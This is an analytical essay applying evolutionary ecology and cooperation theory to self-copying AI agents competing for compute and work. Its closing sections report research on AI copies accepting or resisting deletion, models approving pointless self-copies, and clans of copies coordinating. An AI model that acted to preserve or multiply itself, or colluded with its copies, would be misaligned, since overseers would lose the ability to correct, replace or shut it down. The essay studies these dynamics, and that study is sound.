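MacArthur and Wilson devoted only one paragraph to predicting which traits r- and K-selection would produce, as Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) point out in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*. In 1970 the ecologist Eric Pianka went much further, with a list he had first drawn up for an elementary biology class.

| Trait | r-selection | K-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Fast | Slow |
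| First reproduction | Early | Late |
| Body | Small | Large |
| Breeding | Once | Repeatedly |
| Life | Short | Long |

The list became popular, and ecologists collected a lot of data to compare with it. Some classified a species by a few of its traits and then used the label to predict its environment. Reznick and colleagues cite a 1976 comparison of two lizard species. The species that matured earlier and laid more clutches was labelled "r-selected", and most of the other predictions came true. But the study only superficially checked whether that species had more food, and nobody knew how much either population fluctuated or whether crowding limited it.

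Pianka had better reasons for his r column than for his K column. Early reproduction and fast development do raise the maximum growth rate, but for the K column he mostly wrote down the opposite traits, which do not follow from MacArthur and Wilson's theory. The crowded flies and mosquitoes became better competitors without evolving the other traits in that column. In one study of Soay sheep, a wild Scottish breed, high density favoured small bodies and short generations while low density favoured large bodies and long generations, the reverse of Pianka's pattern.

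The biological evidence gives little reason to expect that AI agents at subsistence would become patient and long-lasting and seldom copy themselves, which is what the list would imply if applied to AI.

### Which stage of life crowding harms

Later models drop the list and ask at which age crowding kills individuals or stops them from reproducing. Let l(x) be the chance that an individual survives to age x, and m(x) the number of offspring it has at that age. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, compare two measures of fitness. One is lifetime offspring,

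R₀ = Σ l(x) m(x)

The other is the growth rate r, which solves

1 = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x)

The factor e^(−rx) gives less weight to offspring that come late, because in a growing population early offspring have more time to multiply.

If crowding mainly kills the young, or reduces births equally at all ages, selection favours the type with the highest R₀. If crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages, selection favours the type with the highest r. Both R₀ and r here are the values the type would have at very low density. Many real populations fall between these two cases.

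The two can conflict. Suppose "quick" agents make two copies after one week and then retire, while "slow" agents train for three weeks, then make four copies and retire.

| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime copies, R₀ | 2 | 4 |
| Growth rate r in an empty market, per week | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Share of new copies that must find work for the type to persist | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Highest extra death rate at all ages that the type can withstand, per week | 0.69 | 0.46 |

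Poverty can favour slow or quick agents, depending on whether it bankrupts established agents as well as newcomers. Suppose clients stay with agents they know, so that crowding mainly hurts newcomers and only a third of new copies find work. Each quick agent then leaves two-thirds of a successor on average and each slow agent leaves one and a third, so the slow type takes over. The same happens if prices fall and every agent keeps running but can afford fewer copies. If lower prices instead bankrupt established agents and newcomers at the same rate, the quick type takes over.

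Deaths from other causes also matter. Trinidad's guppies mature earlier and put more effort into reproduction where large fish prey on them than in streams above waterfalls those fish cannot reach. Reznick and colleagues first attributed this to predators killing mostly adults, but in the field they found a higher death rate with no clear difference between sizes. In the simplest models, an equal rise in deaths across all sizes would not change the age of maturity. It would favour early maturity if crowding mainly harmed the young. Travis and colleagues describe later transplants that support a role for crowding. When researchers moved guppies to new streams, males evolved later maturity only after the populations had become dense.

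For AI agents, the equivalent of a predator could be a newer model that replaces them or an authority that shuts them down. Suppose such events remove 29 per cent of agents every week, whatever their age. A slow agent must survive three weeks before copying, so its expected number of copies falls from 4 to 1.4, which equals a quick agent's. At any higher removal rate, the quick type wins even in a market where crowding hurts only newcomers.

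### Copying now or improving first

The slow agents in this example have to train for three weeks in every generation. Animals face a similar constraint, because each offspring starts small and must grow. But software can often avoid it. If an agent's maker copies its updated weights or notes, the new agent starts with everything the old one learned.

Suppose the first slow agent trains for three weeks and then makes four copies, and its descendants start fully trained and make four copies each after one week. After four weeks, the slow lineage has as many agents as the quick one, and after five it has twice as many. Copying trained agents turns a life-history trade-off (in which putting more resources into growth, survival or reproduction leaves less for the others) into a one-off investment for the lineage.

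The constraint still applies to whatever copying cannot transfer. A new agent may have to earn a client's trust, learn about a particular company or wait for hardware. Even an improvement that copies can inherit takes computing power up front, and an agent at subsistence has none to spare. Unless an owner or lender pays for it, the agent has to make fewer copies for a time.

That delay sets a lineage back more in an empty market than in a full one. In an empty market, a quick lineage grows eightfold while the first slow agent trains. In a full market, rival lineages on average only replace themselves, so a lineage that stops copying loses at most the agents that retire during the pause. Crowding could therefore favour agents that invest in their own training, if someone can finance it.

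### Many short-lived agents or a few lasting ones

A parent with limited resources can have many poorly provisioned offspring or a few well-provisioned ones. In the side-blotched lizards that Travis and colleagues describe, orange-throated individuals lay many eggs and do best at low density, while yellow-throated ones lay large eggs and do best at high density. In great tits, selection favours large clutches at low density and small ones at high density.

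Copying an agent's files costs little, but the copy needs money to run until it earns its own. Suppose an owner has $1,000 to start new agents that each cost $1 an hour to run. The owner could start ten with $100 each, or two with $500 each. If new agents find paid work within a few hours, all of them survive, and ten are better than two. If clients hire only agents with a record that takes 400 hours to build, all ten run out of money after 100 hours, but the two survive.

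Splitting the money among more agents can still be the better choice in a crowded market if success is mostly luck. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of finding its first client in every hour, however long it has been looking. Ten agents searching for up to 100 hours each will then produce more successes on average than two searching for up to 500, because an agent usually needs only one client and stops searching once it finds one. Funding fewer agents more generously, as the lizards do with their offspring, makes sense for software only where the extra money gets an agent past some threshold.

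Ageing limits an agent less than it limits a fruit fly, because the agent's files do not wear out and its owner can stop it for a month and restart it unchanged. An agent is more likely to be retired because a better model replaces it or its client leaves. Spending on durability is therefore worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise fail before it becomes obsolete. For a single hour-long task, an owner may do best to start an agent, let it finish and delete it.

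### Reserves or immediate growth

Saving money instead of spending it on another copy slows growth, but protects the agent when income falls or computing becomes expensive. Travis and colleagues note that in a changing environment without crowding, the fittest type is the one with the highest long-run growth rate. This can differ from the type that grows most in an average month.

Suppose good and bad months are equally common. "Spenders" multiply their numbers by 1.6 in a good month and by 0.6 in a bad one. "Savers" multiply theirs by 1.2 and 0.9.

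| | Spenders | Savers |
|---|---|---|
| Average multiplier per month | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Effect of one good and one bad month together | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Agents left from 100 after ten good and ten bad months | 66 | 216 |

Spenders do better in the average month but still decline, because each month's change multiplies the population left by the month before. A fall of 40 per cent takes a rise of 67 per cent to reverse.

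This result depends on the bad months hitting the whole lineage together. If half the spenders have a good month and half a bad one, the lineage grows by 10 per cent every month and outgrows the savers. Copies of one agent may work for thousands of unrelated clients, which evens out their combined income. But if they all rent computing power from the same supplier, a price rise hits them all at once. An owner who pools the earnings of many agents can also hold one reserve for all of them, so the individual agents need not be inclined to save.

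Protection against attack can compete with growth in the same way. Sarangi and colleagues mention that when researchers selected fly populations for resistance to parasitic wasps, the flies evolved slower feeding and became poorer competitors. An agent that checks each message for fraud uses computing power that a rival saves by not checking. As with training, though, a lineage can develop a more efficient check once and copy it to every member.

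### A fluctuating supply of computing power

Computing power could become scarce for some months, for example because a large buyer rents much of it, and then become cheap again. If the shortage removes most agents, the survivors find plenty of work once it is over, and fast-copying lineages increase their share of the population until the market is full. Dańko and colleagues restrict the term r-selection to populations that spend almost all their time in this kind of regrowth between crashes. In such populations, selection strongly favours short generations.

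Fast copying does not help a lineage survive the shortage itself. For that, an agent needs low running costs, a reserve or the ability to shut down until prices fall. Some northern pitcher-plant mosquitoes stop developing for the winter and can stop again at a later stage, which Bradshaw and Holzapfel describe as a safeguard against an uncertain spring. Software can pause better than a mosquito can, because a stored agent costs almost nothing to keep and does not age. If deep shortages kept recurring, the most successful lineages might be those that shut down early and restart quickly, without the large reserves an animal would need.

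Smaller and more frequent changes would leave the market crowded most of the time, so ability to compete for work would matter more than speed of regrowth. Reznick and colleagues describe simulations in which both crowding and random changes affected either survival or reproduction. Selection usually increased effort on whichever of the two was affected. By analogy, a variable computing price would favour effort on survival over copying if the price mainly determines which agents can stay switched on, and more effort on copying if it mainly determines how many new agents anyone can start.

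Selection can also favour different types as population density changes. In great tits, it favours birds that explore quickly at low density and birds that explore less at high density. A market that alternated between shortage and plenty might preserve both cautious and adventurous agents, although a type that does well enough in both conditions could displace them.

An agent may also change its behaviour with the price of computing. Jewelweed plants from sunny, crowded sites adjust their stem length to their neighbours more than woodland plants do, and in woodland the resulting growth is a disadvantage. An agent could check the price every minute, pausing when it is high and copying itself when it is low. If such flexibility requires few resources, selection would favour it over a fixed strategy of either kind.

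Adaptation to crowding may make some of these cycles milder. Dey and colleagues found that populations of crowding-adapted flies were more stable than their controls, partly because they did not fall as far. If agents that copied more cautiously came to dominate a crowded market, the market would overshoot and collapse less often, but shortages of chips or electricity would continue.

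## Cooperation between unrelated agents under scarcity

In the job-market model, agents that gave away 5 per cent of their income died out unless the giving brought in about as much extra work. Selection can also favour help that reaches copies of the helper. Between unrelated agents, helping must bring some benefit to the helper itself for selection to favour it, and scarcity can reduce or increase that benefit.

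### One round of a public-goods game

Suppose eight agents share a list of clients who do not pay their bills. An agent can spend 1 dollar on computing power to check clients and post what it finds. Each dollar saves the group 4 dollars, or 50 cents per agent, including agents that never check anyone. The list is a public good, a benefit that one agent pays for and others, called free-riders, can use without paying.

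| Contributors among the eight | Gain of each contributor | Gain of each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.00 dollars | (none in the group) |
| 5 | 1.50 dollars | 2.50 dollars |
| 4 | 1.00 dollar | 2.00 dollars |
| 0 | (none in the group) | Nothing |

The group does best if everyone contributes. But a contributor is always 50 cents better off if it stops, because it keeps its dollar and loses only the 50 cents it would have received back. With five contributors, for example, one that stops gains $2 instead of $1.50.

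Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, model groups that form at random. Contributors and free-riders then have equally helpful partners on average, so which type spreads depends only on how much an agent gets back from each dollar it contributes. If each dollar produces 4 dollars of benefit, shared equally by the group, a contributor in a group of eight gets back 50 cents, and free-riders take over. In a group of three, it gets back 1.33 dollars, and contributors take over, even though a free-rider still earns more than the contributors in its own group.

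This sum does not include how poor the agents are, so poverty can affect the result only through another variable, such as group size.

### When free-riding shrinks the population

Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, let income from the game determine how fast agents multiply. In their model, each group has a fixed number of places, and some places stay empty when the population is sparse. If x is the density of contributors, y the density of free-riders and z the share of places that are empty, then

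dx/dt = x(z(f_C + b) − d)

dy/dt = y(z(f_D + b) − d)

Here f_C and f_D are the average gains of contributors and free-riders, b is the birth rate without the public good and d is the death rate. With eight places and a benefit of 4 dollars per dollar contributed, the loop runs as follows:

1. In a crowded population, groups are nearly full. A contributed dollar returns little more than 50 cents to the contributor, so free-riders increase their share.
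2. With fewer contributors there is less of the public good. Births fall below deaths and the population shrinks.
3. More places stay empty. Once fewer than about 48 per cent are full, a contributed dollar returns more than a dollar, and contributors increase their share.
4. The public good recovers, the population grows and the groups fill up again.

The population can settle where the two types do equally well. Depending on the size of the benefit, it gets there directly or through swings that die down. In a very narrow range of benefit sizes, the swings continue indefinitely. But contributors may recover too slowly to prevent extinction. Hauert and colleagues found that this can happen only if agents cannot survive without the public good, meaning that d is larger than b in the model.

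| Total benefit per dollar contributed | Agents can survive without the public good (b = 1, d = 0.8) | Agents cannot survive without it (b = 1, d = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | Only free-riders remain | Everyone dies out |
| 4 dollars | Both types persist | Both types persist, or everyone dies out after a bad start |
| 8 dollars | Only contributors remain | Only contributors remain, or everyone dies out after a bad start |

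A population starts badly if it has too few agents or too many free-riders. In a very sparse population, even contributors die out because they rarely find partners.

Agents at subsistence belong in the last column, extinction, only if they lose a public good that even a few agents with the whole market to themselves could not do without, such as a working payment system. If the list of bad clients disappeared, some agents would go bankrupt, but the price of work would then rise and the rest could carry on.

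The loop also depends on groups shrinking along with the population, which may not happen with software. If a million agents share one list and half of them disappear, a contributor still gets back almost nothing from its own dollar. The model better fits small trades, where losing a few agents makes a noticeable difference.

The effect of scarcity on cooperation also depends on what causes the scarcity. When agents copy themselves until they reach subsistence, they fill their groups, and full groups favour free-riders. A high death rate makes the groups smaller. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that high mortality can help cooperators invade, but only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

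### Free-riders in yeast

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, measured such a loop in baker's yeast. To live on sucrose, a yeast cell makes an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. The cell captures only about 1 per cent of these sugars, and the rest drift away to other cells. Sanchez and Gore mixed normal yeast with a "cheater" strain that lacks the gene for the enzyme and so avoids the burden of making it. Every day they let the cultures grow for 23.5 hours and then diluted them 667-fold in fresh medium.

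Cheaters grow faster than producers in a dense culture, where there is plenty of simple sugar for everyone. In a sparse culture there is little sugar beyond the 1 per cent that producers capture, so producers grow slowly and cheaters grow even more slowly. The feedback therefore comes from the producer's private share of the benefit and does not require a change in group size. It could operate among software agents even if they all used the same public good.

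Sanchez and Gore followed 60 mixed cultures with different starting points for about 50 generations. Those that started with enough cells and enough producers spiralled towards a population with about 9 per cent producers. The others collapsed even as their share of producers rose.

The cheaters reduced the number of cells in a stable mixed culture by less than 10 per cent, compared with a culture of producers alone. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) even argue from experiments and models of yeast that a group can do best with some cheats in it.

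But the mixed cultures were much easier to destroy. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold on a single day, all six mixed ones died and all six pure ones recovered. Only one of six mixed cultures survived a sudden, permanent increase in daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, but all six survived when the increase came in two steps ten days apart.

A market in which one agent in eleven maintained the shared tools might likewise look healthy until computing power suddenly became expensive. Average income before the shock would give little warning. If the price rose more slowly, contributors would have time to become more common.

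### Why harsh conditions can favour cooperators later

Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013), in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*, simulated agents that move around a space and interact in pairs, with a cost of living deducted at every step. A defector always does better than a cooperator in a single meeting. Raising the cost of living at first hurt cooperators more than defectors, but in the long run cooperators made up a larger share of the population.

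Suppose two cooperators earn 3 dollars each when they meet, and two defectors earn 1 dollar each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 dollar and the defector earns 5.

| Meeting | Net gain if running costs are 50 cents | Net gain if running costs are 2 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Cooperator with defector | −1.50 | −3.00 |
| Defector with cooperator | 4.50 | 3.00 |
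| Defector with defector | 0.50 | −1.00 |

At first, high running costs make cooperators go bankrupt sooner when defectors exploit them. A cooperator with 6 dollars saved survives four meetings with defectors in the cheap market but only two in the expensive one. Later, the defectors run out of cooperators to exploit. They can still cover their costs by dealing with one another in the cheap market, but in the expensive one they go bankrupt, while groups made up mostly of cooperators survive.

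The share of cooperators can therefore fall in every region and still rise overall. Suppose one region has 90 cooperators among 100 agents and another has 10 among 100. After a hard period, the first still has 100 agents, 80 of them cooperators, while the second has shrunk to 20 agents, one of them a cooperator. The cooperators' share has fallen in both regions, but across the two it has risen from 50 per cent to about 68. Agents from the first region can now move into the space left in the second.

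This works only if the defectors die before they find new victims. *Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation* reports another simulation, in which cooperation was most likely when resource patches were far apart and rainfall was unpredictable, because non-cooperators used up the resources near them. An AI agent can switch online platforms in seconds, so distance would not protect cooperators, but platforms or companies that screened newcomers might.

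Smaldino, Newson and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family*, which models family groups. Helping with other people's children became more common in harsher conditions, where children took more resources to raise. Young people in the model learned whether to help from the adults in their family group, so helping spread whenever helpful families raised more children, whoever the children's parents were. Agents that copied only themselves would not spread their neighbours' helpfulness in this way, but a company might if it used its most profitable team as the template for new ones.

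The closest evidence from software concerns theft. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes self-copying programs that run on limited energy, some of which steal it from others. The thieves failed to take over, both when all programs mixed freely and when each interacted only with its neighbours on a grid. Making theft more efficient did not increase the number of surviving thieves, so inefficiency was probably not what held them back. However, refraining from theft is a less demanding trait than giving up resources to help another program.

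In other models, harshness can either encourage or discourage cooperation. In the two-player game of *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, a harsher environment encourages fairly similar partners to cooperate when cooperation requires a large sacrifice and discourages them when it requires a small one. The pattern reverses for very different partners. Shen and Rubenstein (2026), reviewing animal species in which several adults care for the young, likewise conclude that both harsh and benign environments can promote such care.

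### Fast, wasteful users of a shared resource

Using less of a shared resource can also be a form of cooperation. In *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) studied a trade-off between how quickly cells make ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, and how much of it they get from each unit of food. Fermentation yields 2 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose, while respiration can in theory yield up to 38, according to *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?*.

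Suppose a fermenting cell uses 40 glucose molecules in the time a respiring cell uses one. The fermenting cell makes 80 ATP while the respiring cell makes 38, so it grows faster while the sugar lasts. The respiring cell would get 19 times as much energy from the same sugar, but in a well-mixed culture its neighbours eat most of what it saves. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore treat slow, efficient use as cooperation. They argue that it may evolve where cells are spatially separated, because the cells that save food then keep more of it. When yeast strains with the two kinds of metabolism have competed, they have coexisted under some conditions, and one strain has died out under others.

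Like the advertisers in the job-market model, a wasteful type of agent can displace a more efficient one if it wins work fast enough. Suppose a new type wins work three times as fast as residents by making many attempts at once, but the extra computing cuts the number of copies each job pays for from 0.1 to 0.04. The new type breaks even at about 8,300 open jobs, while residents need 10,000, so it displaces them. Each new agent needs 25 jobs a week instead of 10, so the market ends up with about 240 agents instead of 667. If each job paid for only 0.03 copies, the new type would need about 11,100 open jobs and could not displace the residents.

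In that example the wasteful agents pay for their own computing and still win, because they take jobs from a pool that everyone shares. If they also drew on a shared free allowance of computing power, even more wasteful agents could win, so charging for computing removes only part of the problem.

Yeast strains do not always face this trade-off. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that when glucose was limited, strains that used it faster grew less per unit of glucose, with a correlation of −0.74. The relationship disappeared when the comparison included a rich medium. A follow-up with more strains, *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations*, also found no trade-off in rich medium. It suggests that fast and efficient yeasts seldom come into conflict because they mostly live in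 different places. Fast and efficient AI agents might also end up doing different kinds of work.

Scarcity can discourage some wasted effort. In *Involution Game with Migration and Spatial Heterogeneity of Social Resources*, Li, Ge and Shi (2026) simulated agents that divide a fixed resource in proportion to their effort, much as advertisers divide a fixed flow of work. High effort reduced an agent's payoff by twice as much as low effort did. When agents could not move, none chose high effort if resources were scarce, and nearly all did if resources were abundant. The reduction is the same however small the prize, so extra effort is less likely to be worthwhile when there is little to win.

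Crowding had the opposite effect. When a moderate supply was spread evenly and agents could move, increasing their number from 2,000 to 3,000 raised the share choosing high effort from about 75 per cent to 99 per cent. The model fixed the number of agents within each run, so it leaves out the copying that would crowd a rich market.

### What decides whether helping pays

A contributor's own return depends on who receives the benefit. If the eight agents with the shared list became a thousand, and each dollar still saved 4 dollars in total, a contributor's share would fall from 50 cents to 0.4 cents. Checking clients would then be worthwhile only if the agent could use what it found before posting it, and if that head start was worth nearly the whole dollar. A small private advantage is worth more when there is little else to live on. Yeast producers persisted while keeping only 1 per cent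 of the simple sugar they made, because a thin culture contained almost no other simple sugar.

Excluding free-riders makes contributing more profitable than free-riding, even in large groups. Suppose five of the original eight agents contribute and close the list to the other three. Each contributor still gains 1.50 dollars, while the free-riders' gain drops from 2.50 dollars to nothing. If checking who has paid costs each member 20 cents, contributors still come out ahead. But covering these costs takes at least three contributors, so a lone contributor would start such a club at a loss. Exclusion is also weak if an agent can come back under a new name, which is easy for software.

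Partners that meet repeatedly can return help, and the return is larger when one of them is close to death. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman, in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, describe vampire bats, which starve after about two nights without food. Bats that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates, including unrelated ones they have known for a long time. Whitlock and colleagues argue that such reciprocity requires partners to differ in how much they have.

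Suppose an agent gives 5 spare dollars to a partner that has an empty account and would otherwise shut down. If being rescued is worth 100 dollars to either of them, the gift pays off as long as the chance of a rescue in return is above 5 per cent. Between two comfortable agents, 5 dollars is worth about 5 dollars to both, so repayment would have to be nearly certain. Scarcity makes rescue more valuable, but it also makes the partner more likely to fail before it can repay. If a rise in computing prices empties every account at once, no agent can rescue another.

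In simulations, Andras, Lazarus and Roberts found that selfish individuals cooperate more when their resources are less predictable, and they argue that harsh environments make resources seem less predictable (*Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, 2007). Hardship can also make each contribution more necessary. If eight agents must all pay towards a defence against an attack that would bankrupt them, any agent that refuses goes bankrupt with the others. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* makes this argument for animals that need many group members to catch large prey or hold a territory.

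An agent close to death can also be more dangerous, because it has less to lose. In 1990 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published a model of fatal fighting, in which contests turn violent when the disputed resource is worth more than the loser's future. In a simple version, two agents want a contract worth V, and each has a future worth F. An agent that backs down keeps F. An agent that fights, perhaps by reporting its rival to the platform for fraud, has an even chance of winning the contract and keeping its future, and an even chance of being deleted by the platform. Fighting is therefore worth (V + F)/2 on average, which is more than F only if V is larger than F.

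In the trade where copying stops at 1.50 dollars an hour, a new agent's future is worth 500 dollars, the same as the cost of replacing it. A ten-hour job earns 5 dollars above running costs, so a fight over it that could end in deletion is worthwhile only for an agent with less than ten hours left. For a contract worth more than 500 dollars, such a fight would be worthwhile even for a new agent. Cheaper copying lowers that threshold, because competition brings the value of an agent's future down to the cost of replacing it. When copying is cheap, deleting the loser is a weak deterrent, and a penalty would have to fall on its owner or its whole lineage to have much effect.

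## Cooperation among copies of the same agent

An agent that helps an unrelated agent needs something in return, but an agent that helps its own copy may not. The copy has the same disposition to help, so if the copy multiplies, the disposition can spread even though the helper is worse off. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens. Help that costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, both measured in fitness, spreads if

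rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. Copies look like the ideal case. If r is 1, any help that is worth more than it costs should spread, even when an agent shuts down so that a busier copy can use its computing power.

### Relatedness depends on the competitors

It is a common mistake to read r as the share of genes, or of code, that two individuals have in common. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a definition that takes the competitors into account:

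r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

Q is the chance that helper and receiver carry the same version of the trait, and Q̄ is the chance that two random members of the population do. *Sperm Sociality* gives the example of a gene with two equally common versions. Unrelated people have the same version half the time and sisters three-quarters of the time, so r is one half for sisters. Relatedness depends only on the part of the genome that drives the behaviour. By the same logic, two agents with identical weights but different instructions are unrelated with respect to a habit that comes from those instructions.

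Suppose a company has computing power for exactly 100 agents and divides it each week in proportion to what the agents earned. Each agent earns $1 on its own. Each agent in lineage A gives up 10 cents to raise another A copy's earnings by 30 cents, so every A ends up with $1.20.

| A's among the 100 agents | Total earnings | A's the next week | Change in A's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 dollars | 11.8 | +18 per cent |
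| 50 | 110 dollars | 54.5 | +9 per cent |
| 90 | 118 dollars | 91.5 | +2 per cent |
| 100 | 120 dollars | 100 | None |

While other lineages compete, the relatedness (r) between two A's is 1, and A spreads by replacing the others. Once every agent is an A, the formula for r gives 0/0 because no variation is left for selection to act on. Helping still makes the company richer, but it no longer changes any frequencies.

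A lineage that has taken over is also vulnerable to free-riders from within. If an edit or a copying error produces an A that accepts help and gives none, it earns 1.30 dollars, and its descendants at first multiply by about 8 per cent a week. The helpers can't tell free-riders from other helpers, so their help goes to random members of the population and r is about zero.

### When copies compete for the same places

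Copies often work side by side, which can make them each other's main rivals. Suppose the company budgets for 50 places in each of two departments, one staffed by A's and the other by an unhelpful lineage B. The A's still earn 1.20 dollars each, but lineage A gains nothing because its department is fixed at 50 places. If the company based each department's budget on its earnings, the A's would grow to 54.5 places, as before.

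Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that this effect can cancel the advantage of living among relatives completely. In his model, each patch of land has N breeding places. Offspring stay on their home patch with probability s or else move far away. An altruist pays c and produces a total benefit b, which all N breeders on the patch share, including the altruist. The b − c extra offspring then compete for places. A fraction s of them stay at home, and the individuals they displace are natives with probability s. For organisms that copy themselves, the net effect on the altruist's genes is

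W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

where R is the altruist's relatedness to a random offspring born on the patch.

With four breeders per patch, R is 0.31 if half the offspring stay at home and 0.64 if 90 per cent do. In both cases, help spreads only if b is more than four times c, so that the altruist's own quarter of the benefit exceeds c. The higher relatedness doesn't make help spread more easily because the extra competition cancels its effect exactly, whatever the patch size and however many offspring leave.

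The timing of the help can change this result. Taylor notes that selection can favour altruism just before the offspring disperse, since those who benefit will then compete mostly with strangers. This would apply to copies that train one another before their owner sends them to different markets, but not to copies that share tips about one crowded job board. The cancellation also depends on each patch having a fixed number of places.

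Fig wasps are an extreme case of local competition. In many species the males have no wings and mate only inside the fruit where they developed, so they compete only with other males from the same fruit. In some of these species they fight with mandibles that can cut off a rival's head. *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* (West, Pen and Griffin, 2002) reports that injuries are not significantly less common in species where the competing males are more closely related. When a male spares a brother, any extra matings the brother gets are lost by another male who is, on average, just as closely related.

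Relatedness and local competition usually rise together in nature, which makes their effects hard to separate. In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling varied them independently in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When iron is scarce, the normal strain releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron and that neighbouring cells can then take up. A mutant strain does not make the main siderophore but can use what its neighbours release.

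Each population lived in 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of the two strains. To create high relatedness, the researchers started each tube with a single clone, and to create low relatedness, they used two. To create global competition, they mixed the cultures from all the tubes before picking bacteria for the next round, so a tube that had grown well supplied more of them. To create local competition, they took the same number from every tube. They ran four replicates of each of the four combinations for about 42 generations.

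Siderophore producers became more common only when high relatedness was combined with global competition. The mutants increased in two of the other three combinations, and the third showed no significant change. Relatedness also made less difference when competition was local, which makes sense because a tube full of producers gains no advantage from growing well if every tube has the same quota.

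Hamilton's rule can handle these cases if relatedness, r, is measured relative to the local competitors, as Queller (1994) showed in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations*. In the department staffed entirely by A's, a copy is no more related to the helper than the agent it will displace is. How an owner divides computing power could therefore matter as much as how similar the agents are. A fixed budget for each team removes the advantage of helping copies on the same team, even if the whole company has many rivals.

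### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of a mind could cooperate far more closely than relatives normally do. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expected such groups to be much more productive, mainly because they could copy and delete members without objections.

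For example, a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test one saved version exhaustively for loyalty, then run each copy too briefly for its values to change. At subsistence, even a modest advantage would let the group outbid other emulations for hardware until the more self-concerned ones could no longer afford to run.

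This only works if the members consent to deletion, or at least don't resist. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Emulations with a similar view might accept deletion because their copies would survive, and others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another, since it cares about all of them.

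Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested something close to this. They trained five open-weight models on short statements that "I" refers to the model's weights, its model family, its goal, its preferences or the single running process, without expressing any wishes. The models then considered a proposal to shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to a substitute.

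| What the model learned to identify with | Approves if the substitute is identical | Approves if the substitute is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Weights | 74 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Model family | 74 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Goal | 95 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Preferences | 84 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Running process | 11 per cent | 5 per cent |

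Models that had learned to see themselves as copyable mostly accepted deletion in favour of a copy. They also approved extra copies of themselves that served no purpose 42 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the untrained models. The models made these choices in hypothetical scenarios and had no means to act on them. Still, the results suggest that a developer could produce the attitude Shulman described without intending to.

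In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that emulations would need such devotion. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains, and that an emulation can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer earn enough to cover its running costs. A group that keeps its values shared by repeatedly restarting from one version also loses much of what its members have learned, because copies that do different jobs learn different things and there may be no easy way to merge them. AI agents may lose less than emulated brains would, because they can pass on written notes.

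Hanson did expect some coordination among copies. If it pays to train one worker intensively and copy that worker for a whole trade, the copies will agree on values more easily and coordinate a bit better. In *The Age of Em* he calls all the copies of one person a clan and treats it as a natural unit for trust and finance. Members of a clan can be close-knit without being willing to die for it.

### What would hold a clan together

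Identical values are not enough to make copies cooperate. If each copy wants to fill its own account, they compete for every dollar. Their goals align only if they all want the same outcome, such as higher total earnings for the lineage or the success of one project. Copies that work for competing clients may therefore have little reason to cooperate.

Self-interested copies could still cooperate if each expects the other to reason as it does. In the earlier game, two cooperators earn 3 dollars each, two defectors earn 1 dollar each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5. Suppose two copies are cooperating, and one believes that if it defects, the other will too with probability q. It then expects to earn 5 − 4q dollars by defecting, which is less than 3 if q is above one half. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

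Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Exact copies can reach the best outcome that is the same for everyone, but the guarantee weakens quickly as groups grow. If q is 95 per cent, each player's payoff can fall short of that outcome by at most 5 per cent of the gap between the game's best and worst payoffs when there is one partner, and by at most 62 per cent when there are 19.

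Enforcement can make copies cooperate even if they don't share a goal or trust each other's reasoning. A clan could inspect its members' logs, cut off any that cheat and compensate outsiders for the damage. It would have a reason to do so if clients held the whole lineage responsible for what each copy did. But inspection costs money, and the inspectors may be copies with the same faults as the agents they inspect.

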